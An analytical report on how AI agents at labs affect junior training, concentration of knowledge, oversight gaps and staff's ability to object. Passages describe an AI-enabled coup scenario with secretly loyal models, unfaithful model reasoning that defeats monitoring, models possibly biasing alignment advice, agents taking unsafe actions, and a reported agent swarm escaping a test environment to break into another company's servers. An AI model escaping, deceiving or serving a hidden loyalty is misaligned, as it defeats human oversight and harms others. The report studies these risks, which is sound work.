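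GPT-4o is far behind current models, and in this experiment it only answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents, because writing a question for a chat assistant at least requires some thought about the problem. Labs that want juniors to practise without AI may also find that hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilot studies, 25% to 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

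### What staff at the labs describe

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its staff and interviewed 53 of them. More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. The best models they had were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have long since replaced, so the share they can fully delegate is probably higher now.

Even then, staff were asking Claude questions before asking their colleagues. One employee estimated that they took 80–90% of their questions to Claude. About half of those interviewed said they worked with their teams as much as before, but others had fewer chances to mentor or collaborate.

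Some worried about what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision": people need coding skills to supervise Claude, but may lose them by relying on it. A security engineer said that Claude once proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way," as a talented junior might, and that only an experienced person would have recognized the problem. A senior engineer felt safe using Claude because they had learned to program "the hard way," but thought someone earlier in their career would need to make a deliberate effort to keep improving.

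The survey was not anonymous, which gave employees some reason to praise the company's product, so their complaints are somewhat more believable than their praise. Staff with strong opinions may also have been more likely to take part.

A year later, OpenAI reported that attendance had fallen during 2026 at several teams' office hours, where researchers could bring experiments that weren't working. One team had stopped holding office hours and used the time to improve its systems. Posts to a main technical help channel had also fallen, and as far as OpenAI knew, the questions had not moved to another channel staffed by people. OpenAI described the office-hours evidence as anecdotal and saw the change as the removal of a bottleneck.

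Asking an agent is surely better than going to office hours for a researcher who needs a run fixed by the afternoon. But at office hours a junior can watch an experienced engineer narrow down a fault, and the engineer learns what confuses newcomers. Neither company has published a test of whether its juniors now understand more or less than before.

### The case for learning from agents

Agents may well be better teachers than busy colleagues. They answer immediately, at any hour, and nobody has to feel embarrassed about repeating a basic question. The senior engineer at Anthropic who regretted that juniors asked fewer questions also said they "learn faster" and get better answers.

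Agents also let juniors attempt more. Another senior engineer at Anthropic saw junior colleagues choosing bolder projects. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, found that 36.9% described doing work that had been beyond their reach. A junior who would once have spent three months cleaning data for someone else's experiment could now run a small study of their own. They would have to choose a question, design a comparison and decide whether to believe the result, which is much closer to a senior's job.

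Some of the lost skills may also not be worth keeping. Early programmers managed a computer's memory by hand. Modern languages do it for them, and most engineers no longer know the details or need to. But this comparison applies to research only if agents are as dependable as the software that manages memory. That software almost never fails, whereas OpenAI's researchers still often have to step in when agents work on longer tasks.

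Experiments support the optimists too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on a test they took without it immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead, though this lead could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Across fourteen other studies that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, the average gain was 0.19 standard deviations.

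Other experiments found harm. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, a 2026 paper, describes an experiment in which researchers gave 354 people 15 fraction problems and let about half of them ask an AI for the answers. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and set three more problems. The people who had used AI did worse on these and persisted less.

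### Why the results differ

The best-supported explanation is that AI's effect on learning depends on whether the learner or the AI does the thinking. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of this research, describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam without it. Students with a version that gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI evaluated their attempts, and most of the measured skills improved by about one standard deviation.

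Contractor and Reyes saw a similar split among their students. Those who asked the AI to explain things kept their gains, while those who had it write the essay lost their advantage within a week. Fan cautions that the cause is not established. Researchers have randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot, but not to different amounts of thinking.

The instructions may also have mattered. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and gave them a lottery ticket for each correct answer. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish quickly and paid them all the same amount. A junior researcher working to a deadline is in a situation more like the programmers'. The two experiments also tested different things. A chatbot can explain how gene editing works, but people seem to learn debugging largely by making errors and fixing them.

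How much people learn from AI tools may also depend on their experience. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. If the same is true in AI research, senior researchers will learn more from working with agents than junior researchers will. The evidence on customer-support staff is more encouraging, because they seem to have learned from AI suggestions while doing their ordinary work.

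None of these experiments measured research judgement, which takes years to develop. But they suggest that the same agents could raise or lower the learning rate q, on which a lab's future supply of seniors depends. The rate is likely to fall if managers ask juniors only for finished work.

### Paying for training with work

A lab could ask juniors to learn as well as produce, but somebody has to pay for the time this takes. In most apprenticeships the junior pays, by working for less than the work is worth. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a junior's work is worth $400,000 a year to a lab and that teaching them takes $150,000 of a senior's time. The lab can then pay the junior up to $250,000 without losing money. If an agent can do the same work for $100,000, the junior's work is worth at most that much to the lab, and the junior would have to pay the lab $50,000 a year for it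 to break even.

Some juniors would gladly pay for training that leads to a career worth millions, but most don't have the money. They can't easily borrow it either, because a lender cannot repossess what somebody has learned. Ide models an economy with this problem, in which juniors can offer only their labor in exchange for training, and automation makes that labor less valuable just as expertise becomes more valuable. Garicano and Rayo (2025) study a single expert and novice, and examine when AI leaves an apprenticeship worthwhile for both.

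In Ide's model, automation can make the next generation less skilled even if every junior keeps a job. Suppose there are as many juniors as experts, and each expert who runs a project needs four juniors. The best quarter of experts can then employ and train all the juniors. If machines take over half of the juniors' work, each expert needs only two, and the second-best quarter can find staff too. Output rises immediately because more projects go ahead. But half of the juniors now learn from weaker experts, and juniors in the model become exactly as good as their mentors.

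In AI research, this would mean that graduates who would once have joined a leading lab still find work, but at companies with less to teach them, so employment figures would not show the lost training. Ide cites anecdotal reports of graduates taking jobs at mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them, but there is little direct evidence so far.

Automation can also increase the number of juniors who learn from the best experts. If it saves experts so much time that each can run twice as many projects, they will need four juniors again, and if it saves them even more, they will need more than before. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, possibly because experts' attention is limited. A lab might be an exception, since it always has more experiments to run, but only if its seniors staff the additional experiments with people as well as agents.

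In the basic version of Ide's model, juniors learn everything an expert knows just by working for one. The residents Beane studied were in the operating room with some of the best surgeons in the country, but most did not learn to use the robot.

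## How many people still understand the work

Suppose a senior researcher and six juniors build a filter that removes bad documents from a model's training data. One junior writes the rules for spotting duplicates, another tests them on medical texts, and a third finds out why the filter keeps deleting poetry. By the end, all seven people know something about the filter, and two or three know most of it. If the senior researcher builds the same filter with six AI agents, the lab probably gets it sooner, but only one person knows how it works, and that person may never learn about the problem with poetry.

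Knowledge concentration means that few people understand how and why a lab built a system. Access to information about the work and authority to decide what happens to it can also narrow to a few people, but the three don't always change together.

### Understanding, access and authority

Someone understands a piece of research if they can explain what it does, why it was built that way and how it might fail. In a human team, this understanding spreads as people work, because junior researchers write different parts, read each other's code and explain problems to the senior researcher. A senior researcher who directs AI agents sets a goal and looks at the result. They may know the overall design very well, but the agents made many of the smaller choices, which perhaps no person has thought about.

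Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years, because people struggle to keep that much unfamiliar code in mind. The fixes worked, so giving the job to Claude was probably the right choice, but anyone who had spent four years on it would have come to know the code extremely well.

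A researcher who helps a colleague with a script learns that the colleague's experiment exists. One Anthropic employee described work as having run on "a gift economy of small favors" like this, each of which created "a little mutual awareness." Claude is faster, the employee wrote, but each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration." If a senior researcher asks an agent instead, the exchange stays in that researcher's own session, where colleagues have no reason to look even if they have permission.

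Replacing the six juniors with agents shifts authority, even though the same senior approves the filter in both cases. The juniors made hundreds of small decisions, and the senior had to persuade them that the plan made sense. With agents, the senior has more control over the project as a whole, but the agents make the small decisions. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve work that AI "leads," in Anthropic's sense, without understanding it, so someone can keep the authority to approve a system after losing the ability to explain it.

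The number of people who understand a system matters most when one of them leaves. Suppose a lab has 100 systems and each researcher has a one-in-five chance of leaving in a given year. If only one person understands each system, the lab can expect to lose its last expert on 20 of them. With two people per system, it can expect to lose the last expert on 4, and with three, on fewer than 1. These figures assume that people leave independently, so a second expert gives less protection if a rival hires a whole team.

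A successor can receive the departed senior's authority the same afternoon and the files soon after, but understanding the work takes much longer. For important systems, Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving people two months after an expert leaves to show that they understand what they are building on. On a human team, the successor could ask the six juniors, but if agents did the work, there may be nobody to ask. This is particularly likely at a company like Anthropic, where half of the engineers in the LinkedIn sample had joined in the previous ten months.

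### What researchers at the labs describe

Daniel Selsam, who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years, writes in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research driven by models. Ownership here seems to mean knowing the work well enough to answer for it. In another passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, Selsam adds that researchers and engineers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world."

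If a researcher asks a model to write an experiment, run it and summarize the result, the researcher sees only the model's description at every step, and may be unable to tell an error in the description from a real finding. This is a larger change than no longer reading code. Losing the will to check also matters, because a researcher who can still read the code may not bother after an agent's last fifty changes have all worked.

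Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that there was "no choice but to ask another astra" to read what the first one had produced. roon said people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described good days when nothing they did seemed to matter because everything was automated, and bad days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why." This person's lack of understanding apparently caused problems only on the bad days.

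These are three people at companies with thousands of employees. Selsam was also arguing that AI could destroy humanity, and Bodkin and colleagues chose their quotations to support a proposal for testing what researchers understand. But people who are happy with the change describe similar practices. At a software conference in November 2026, the OpenAI engineer Brian Yang explained how the company built ChatGPT's advertising product with agents and no human-written code. According to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), Yang described engineers as managers who review agents' proposed changes in batches. He also mentioned sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents.

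Some people at the labs therefore probably now read little of the code they are responsible for. How much they understand is less certain, since some managers of large human teams know their systems very well without reading every line.

### Code review in open-source AI projects

In most software projects, a colleague reads each proposed change before it joins the shared code and comments on particular lines. This catches mistakes and means that at least two people have looked at the change. Bodkin and colleagues used these comments as an indirect measure of human attention.

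The study compared activity in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI between two periods: January to March 2024, before coding agents were in common use, and October 2025 to June 2026. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose from about 6,300 lines in early 2024 to 17,700 in spring 2026, an increase of 183%. The table leaves out accounts that submit very large numbers of changes. Its last two rows are derived from the study's monthly totals.

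| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no detected AI use | June 2026, AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

People still review nearly 80% of the changes that show no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes is typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors rather than their number of changes, so a few busy projects may account for it.

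The number of comments per line fell much further, to 46% of the early 2024 rate for changes without detected AI use and 36% for AI-assisted ones, mostly because the changes got longer. Reviewers left about a quarter fewer comments on each change, whether or not AI had helped to write it, but changes without detected AI use were 65% longer and AI-assisted ones were more than twice as long. We would expect this if reviewers spend roughly the same time on a change however long it is. It could also happen if agents add a lot of routine code, such as tests, that needs no comment.

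The study separately tracked 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and a fifth in June 2026. A senior directing many agents might produce code at a similar rate, but Bodkin and colleagues did not check what the changes contained, and many could be routine updates. In projects that were active throughout the study, the review rate for such accounts was still 44% in June.

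Open-source projects may be a poor guide to labs. Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI use in only 17% of changes in spring 2026, whereas Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. The true open-source share must be higher, because some tools leave no trace. Contributors with no detected AI use also more than doubled their output, which suggests that many of them were using AI. Open-source reviewers often check code from people they have never met and may communicate with them mainly through written comments, whereas engineers at a lab can discuss a change in person.

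Labs also use automated reviewers. Anthropic has Claude check every proposed change, and calculated that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. If an automated reviewer finds the small mistakes first, human reviewers have less to comment on.

Teams may also leave fewer review comments without understanding the work any less. 龙's *Codex主管Tibo* summarizes a podcast interview with Tibo Sottiaux, who runs Codex at OpenAI. Sottiaux argued that code review has always been valuable for more than finding bugs, because it helps people exchange information and agree on what they are trying to do, ideally before anyone writes the code. If a team now has that discussion earlier, it will leave fewer comments and may understand the work better. Reviewers may also ask an agent, rather than the author, to explain a confusing change. They still learn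 how it works, but the author doesn't find out that it was confusing.

A team can also have excellent review figures and still understand its work poorly. Bodkin and colleagues give an invented example of a five-person team whose agents wrote most of a program that runs experiments and automatically passes the best model to other teams. A person had reviewed every change. The team leader believed that the program left out any experiment that stopped early, but it filled in the missing scores with the median of the completed experiments. The program could therefore choose the model from a failed experiment as the best, and nobody on the team knew whether that had happened.

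### The oversight gap

How much this matters depends on how much checking the research needs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing agents' work for errors. The oversight gap is then

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

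A lab's expertise, staff and tools limit how much its oversight can achieve. But a lab that has enough of all three may still not use them, because checking takes time and money.

By producing more work, agents can widen the gap between what needs checking and what people can check. They may also make more mistakes than people, or mistakes that are harder to notice. If agents speed up progress, each decision to build a new model carries higher stakes. The lab may also employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors.

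Other effects narrow the gap. Agents give researchers more time for checking, and they leave detailed records of their work. A lab can monitor agents continuously, which human employees would not accept. Agents can also help build better tools for checking, and may eventually make fewer mistakes than people.

Some invented numbers show how these effects combine. Suppose ten researchers produce work that needs 120 hours of checking a week, and they spend 100 hours on it, leaving a gap of 20 hours. Agents then triple the output, which raises the need to 360 hours, and save each researcher 20 hours a week. If the researchers spend half of the saved time on checking, they check for 200 hours and the gap grows to 160. Tools that halve the time each check takes would reduce the need to 180 hours and close the gap. But if the lab then kept only five researchers, they would check for only 100 hours,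 and the gap would be 80.

Chan and colleagues note that researchers could use the saved time to make models more capable rather than to check work, which would increase the need for oversight. Hours are also a crude measure, because someone who helped build a system will probably find more errors in an hour than someone who has seen only summaries. The gap can therefore widen even if the hours spent checking stay the same. Chan and colleagues describe the direction of each effect but not its size, and propose metrics that labs could collect to measure it.

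Anthropic has reported that human code review has become a bottleneck. This is slightly reassuring, since it means that people still review some of the work before it goes ahead. The lab could remove the bottleneck by hiring reviewers, giving them better tools, or letting more changes through without human review. The last option would be the cheapest way to speed up the work, but it would widen the gap between what the lab produces and what its staff understand, unless automated review was good enough to replace what people did.

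### How agents could spread knowledge

A departing junior researcher typically leaves behind code, some notes and a few colleagues who remember conversations. An agent can leave a record of every command it ran and every test that failed, often with written reasoning, and people can search it years later. Sottiaux described how Codex kept such a record of OpenAI's whole project to merge Codex into ChatGPT. The agent had access to the company's Slack channels and documents, and it compiled an account of the project's discussions and decisions.

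Agents can also explain code to anyone who asks. Sottiaux reported getting answers within 30 minutes to almost any question, such as what users think of a feature or which features the company should retire.

Engineers can also work on more parts of a system with an agent's help, which could turn specialists into generalists. If ten engineers were once the sole experts on one system each, and each now knows five of the ten systems reasonably well, an average of five people know each system. If each person has a 1 in 5 chance of leaving in a year, the chance of losing all five is about 1 in 3,000, compared with 1 in 5 for a single expert. But five people with a general idea of the data filter may still know less about how it treats poetry than the junior who fixed it.

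Access to information could therefore become much wider than in a lab full of human juniors, if staff are allowed to see one another's sessions. Labs might not allow this for their most secret projects. But being able to ask an agent how the filter works doesn't give anyone any authority over whether to use it.

### Whether records can replace people who remember

Chan and colleagues compare agents to high-level programming languages, which let people write complex software without dealing with a processor's instructions. Hardly anyone reads those instructions now, and software mostly works as intended. But the program that translates code into instructions follows fixed rules, while an agent may start from a request such as "remove low-quality documents" that leaves many choices open. Sottiaux recommends agreeing on what a piece of software must do and then not worrying much about how it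 works inside. This works well if people have thought of everything the software must do. In the invented example, the team had not checked what happened to experiments that stopped early.

Nobody can read all of the agents' records either. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, considers 10,000 agents that each write 1,000 tokens a second. In a day they would produce about a trillion tokens, roughly ten thousand times as much as 1,000 full-time researchers could read. At three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 180 hours to read what just one of these agents writes in an hour. If the agent were a tenth as fast, the reading would still take 18 hours.

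People therefore have to rely on summaries or searches, usually with the help of another model, and may miss whatever that model leaves out. Lermen also expects people to stop double-checking after the first few summaries turn out to be right. Searching avoids some of this problem because a person can read the original record of a decision, but only if they know which decision to look for.

The records may also be misleading. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks monitoring this reasoning is becoming less effective as a check. People also give false accounts of why they did something, but in a team of seven, other members remember what happened and can contradict them. If several copies of one model built a system and another copy explains it, they may all make the same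 mistake.

Selsam fears that models may soon systematically bias their advice about alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. This would be worse than shared mistakes, because a researcher who asked a model whether its work was safe could get a persuasive but wrong answer. The statement does not show that this has happened, but the possibility is a reason not to let the same model do the work and be the only source of explanations for it.

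Independent tools might help. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan at the research organization Transluce to train one model on many experiments with another, so that the first can answer questions about the second's behavior. For example, people could ask whether the second model has an objective it would not disclose. The aim is for people to be able to "justifiably trust" the answers, but they will first need some way of testing them.

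Records are most useful when somebody knows what to look for. Suppose a year after the lab builds its data filter, users complain that the new model writes terrible poetry. The junior who once stopped the filter from deleting poetry might immediately suspect that a later change broke the fix. An agent that searched the old records could make the same connection, and a lab could have agents compare every complaint with every record, which no person has time to do. It is unclear whether the junior's memory or the agents' search would work better, but the junior might mention the earlier problem without being asked.

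## Whether staff can still object

Someone who notices a problem still has to get somebody to act on it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a failing organization can do this by objecting from inside, which he called voice, or by leaving, which he called exit. Managers pay more attention to a complaint if they fear the person making it will otherwise leave. But when leaving is very easy, people leave without complaining, and those who care most about quality often leave first. Loyalty matters in Hirschman's account because it keeps these people around long enough to argue.

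An objection carries more weight when the lab would struggle to replace the person who raises it. Suppose a junior engineer threatens to resign over a safety test that a lab wants to skip. If finding and training a successor takes six months, the manager has a reason to discuss the test, even if they disagree with the engineer. If an agent can take over the engineer's tasks the same day, the manager no longer has that reason, though the engineer is just as likely to be right.

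The senior researchers who remain could gain influence. If one of them directs agents that do the work of forty people, and is the only person who understands what the agents built, the lab will try hard to keep that researcher. Twenty senior researchers can also agree on a demand more easily than 500 employees. But a lab can win over twenty people with money or interesting projects, or hire people who already agree with it. A walkout by nineteen would also fail if the twentieth could direct everyone's agents.

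Brookings' *Researchers United*, a commentary by a venture capitalist, attributes AI researchers' influence to their scarcity. It quotes an estimate that perhaps 100 people once knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Lab staff have used this influence to oppose military contracts and to ask the US financial regulator to investigate their own company. The commentary concedes that a single employee probably could not stop a release, and that people with similar ideas often replace those who resign. If staff influence comes from scarcity, agents that make research skills abundant will reduce that influence.

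Staff can also object by resigning publicly. A researcher named Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pre-training research there and at OpenAI. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reports that the resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days and brought together three senators who had disagreed about AI. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a senior colleague publicly agreed with Coxon. Anthropic could surely manage without one researcher, so the letter had force because the public cared what an insider thought. Agents don't directly weaken this kind of protest, but a lab that hires fewer people will have fewer insiders who could do the same.

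### Leaders who need less cooperation

Staff can also object by refusing to do the work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) builds on this a much broader argument about how a small group could use AI to seize power. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and any of these people can refuse an order. Someone who wants to do something illegal on a large scale therefore has to persuade, pay or frighten many others. If AI systems could do all those jobs and were loyal to one person, that person would no longer need anybody's agreement.

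In one scenario, a lab creates an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. The system will therefore obey unethical orders that are legal, possibly including an order to give the next generation of models a secret loyalty to the chief executive. In 2025, creating such a loyalty would have taken so much technical work that somebody would probably have noticed, but if agents did the work, there might be no staff around to notice it.

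The argument assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, as Forethought acknowledges. It also assumes that the systems would obey where a decent employee would refuse, though Davidson and colleagues expect pressure to make AI follow the law and ethical norms. A chief executive without staff would still depend on investors, customers and suppliers, and be subject to the courts. These are reasons to doubt that a coup is close, but a milder form of the problem could arise with the agents labs already have. A research director who wants to skip a safety test has to ask a colleague to start the training run without it, and the colleague will probably ask why, whereas an agent may just start the run.

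Employees' cooperation is also a weaker check than it might seem, because people will go along with a lot of wrongdoing. Volkswagen engineers developed software that cheated on emissions tests, and the company put it in about 11 million cars. Road tests by outside researchers gave the first public sign of the cheating in 2014, years after the engineers began work on the software.

### The chance that somebody speaks up

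A secret that many people know is hard to keep, because only one of them has to talk. If n people know about a problem and each independently reports it with probability p, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 99% when 500 people know and 39% when 50 do. A lab that shrank from 500 informed people to 50 would lose most of this protection. To get back to 99%, each of the 50 would have to be almost nine times as likely to speak up.

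But colleagues don't decide independently. They have the same managers, own shares in the same company, and may all believe that their lab has to stay ahead of its rivals. Suppose that half the time a shared influence, such as this belief or the recent dismissal of a critic, keeps everyone quiet. Otherwise, each person has a 2% chance of speaking up, so the average is still 1%.

| People who know | Each decides independently | Half the time, everyone stays quiet |
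|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 50% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% |
| 5 | 5% | 5% |

With shared silence, there is only a 50% chance that at least one of 500 informed people will report. Cutting the group from 500 to 50 lowers that chance by 18 percentage points, compared with 60 without shared silence. If fear or loyalty already keeps most of a lab's staff quiet, replacing them removes less protection.

The number of staff who know about a project can also fall without anyone losing a job. If a lab with 500 researchers lets only 20 of them see a project, the chance of a report is 18%, even if all 20 decide independently.

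People may also feel less responsible when others could act instead. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students took part in a discussion over an intercom, during which another participant seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. If five people each independently had a 31% chance of going for help, the victim would have an 84% chance of getting it, about the same as with one person who felt solely responsible.

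If reporting at a lab worked like this, a smaller staff might be no worse at raising alarms. But a seizure is obviously an emergency, and the students had nothing to lose by reporting it. A researcher who doubts the safety of a model is less certain that something is wrong and risks their career by reporting it, so feeling more responsible may not be enough to make them speak up.

### Rank and silence

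The management paper *Organizational Silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) tries to explain why whole workforces keep quiet. It argues that managers often dislike criticism and believe they know best, so they make decisions among themselves and don't ask for bad news. Employees conclude that speaking up is useless or dangerous, and they spread this belief by talking to one another. This is a reason to expect silence to be shared, as in the right-hand column of the table. The paper also predicts more silence in organizations with many layers, where the people at the top rarely deal with those at the bottom. A lab with few juniors might do better in this respect.

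This was a theory, but Milliken and Morrison, with Patricia Hewlin, later interviewed 40 employees in consulting, finance and other industries. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), they found that 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. The most common reason was fear that others would think badly of them, for example by seeing them as troublemakers. This fear probably keeps more people quiet than the prospect of dismissal does, though few labs would list it among the risks of replacing staff.

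Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School defines psychological safety as a shared belief among members of a team that it is safe to take risks such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety performed better, and their members were more likely to ask for help and discuss errors.

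Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson examined rank directly in a 2006 study of 23 intensive care units for newborns. Doctors felt safer speaking up than nurses did, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists. These differences were smaller in units where the doctors in charge asked for other people's views and valued them. The study used surveys, so it measured how safe people felt rather than how often they objected.

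If the same is true at labs, juniors are the least likely to speak up, so replacing them with agents would remove fewer objections than the number of juniors suggests. But rank is relative, and an engineer with 12 years of experience who joined last month and reports to a company's founder may feel like the most junior person in the room.

### The night before the *Challenger* launch

Speaking up is also not always enough. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was unusually cold, and they feared the rubber O-rings sealing the rockets' joints would not work properly below 53°F. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failure could cost lives.

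NASA managers on the conference call challenged the evidence, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted them to wait until April. Thiokol's team left the call to confer. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson argued again for a delay, but a senior executive told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided in favor of launching without asking the engineers to vote. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anybody disagreed, and nobody spoke. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

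The reporting formula would give this case a perfect score, because several experienced engineers who understood the hazard warned about it before the launch. Allan McDonald, who directed the booster project at Thiokol, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so another executive signed it. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the engineers' objections. Thiokol's managers also had reason to please NASA, because the company depended on it for a very large contract.

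In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a less obvious explanation for why the engineers failed to stop the launch. O-rings had come back damaged from earlier flights, and each time managers and engineers had found a reason to accept the damage, so that by 1986 they regarded it as normal. NASA's culture also required numbers, and the engineers had only scattered data and a strong suspicion. On Vaughan's account, they lost the argument because they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when managers should have had to show it was safe. A junior researcher who says a training run "looks odd" would have the same difficulty, but so would anyone else without conclusive data.

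### When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board reinstated him and stepped down. Microsoft had offered jobs to all of them. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his removal, and most of the board members who had removed him left.

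This is the clearest case of lab staff forcing a decision, and it fits Hirschman's theory closely because their departure would have destroyed the company and they had somewhere else to go. Almost everyone signed, from recent hires to the chief technology officer. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, though he had voted for the removal as a board member.

But the staff used their power to defeat the body responsible for overseeing the chief executive. Many believed that the board had acted badly and explained itself even worse. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares at a high price was in doubt. This makes the case awkward for people who see staff as a check on leaders. If agents had been able to run OpenAI in 2023, the board could have ignored the letter. Whether that would have been good for safety depends on who was right about Altman.

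### The right to warn

Six months later, in May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, though he believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth. Altman apologized and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company then released former employees from the agreements.

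On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns (Platformer, *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*), and argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They asked the companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns, to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed.

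Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current lab employee to sign by name worked at Google DeepMind. The named signers were mostly experienced researchers, who could expect to find other work. Platformer noted that the group gave few details of the recklessness it alleged, which made its claims hard to judge. The agreements the group was complaining about may have kept it from giving more details.

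By July 2026, many more people were willing to sign a statement under their own names. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Signing was fairly safe because the request was addressed to the government and accused no employer of wrongdoing. Junior employees also take much less risk when they sign after a chief scientist than when they sign first.

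### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the investigation.

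OpenAI said it had "parted ways" with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni because an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but OpenAI did not disclose what they were. The company also denied to NPR that it had abandoned a recent safety commitment (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

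The three researchers responded with an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and said he was told orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' behavior possible to monitor. According to the letter, board members and top executives knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

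Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She had received the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press.

Both sides may be largely right. Someone can break an information policy while trying to make AI safer, and a lab has good reasons to protect secrets that rivals or hackers would want. The letter describes internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation as "being developed in real time." OpenAI could argue that this called for extra caution, while the researchers could argue that nobody knew where the limits were. Without the details of the alleged violations, people outside the company can't tell which side is closer to the truth.

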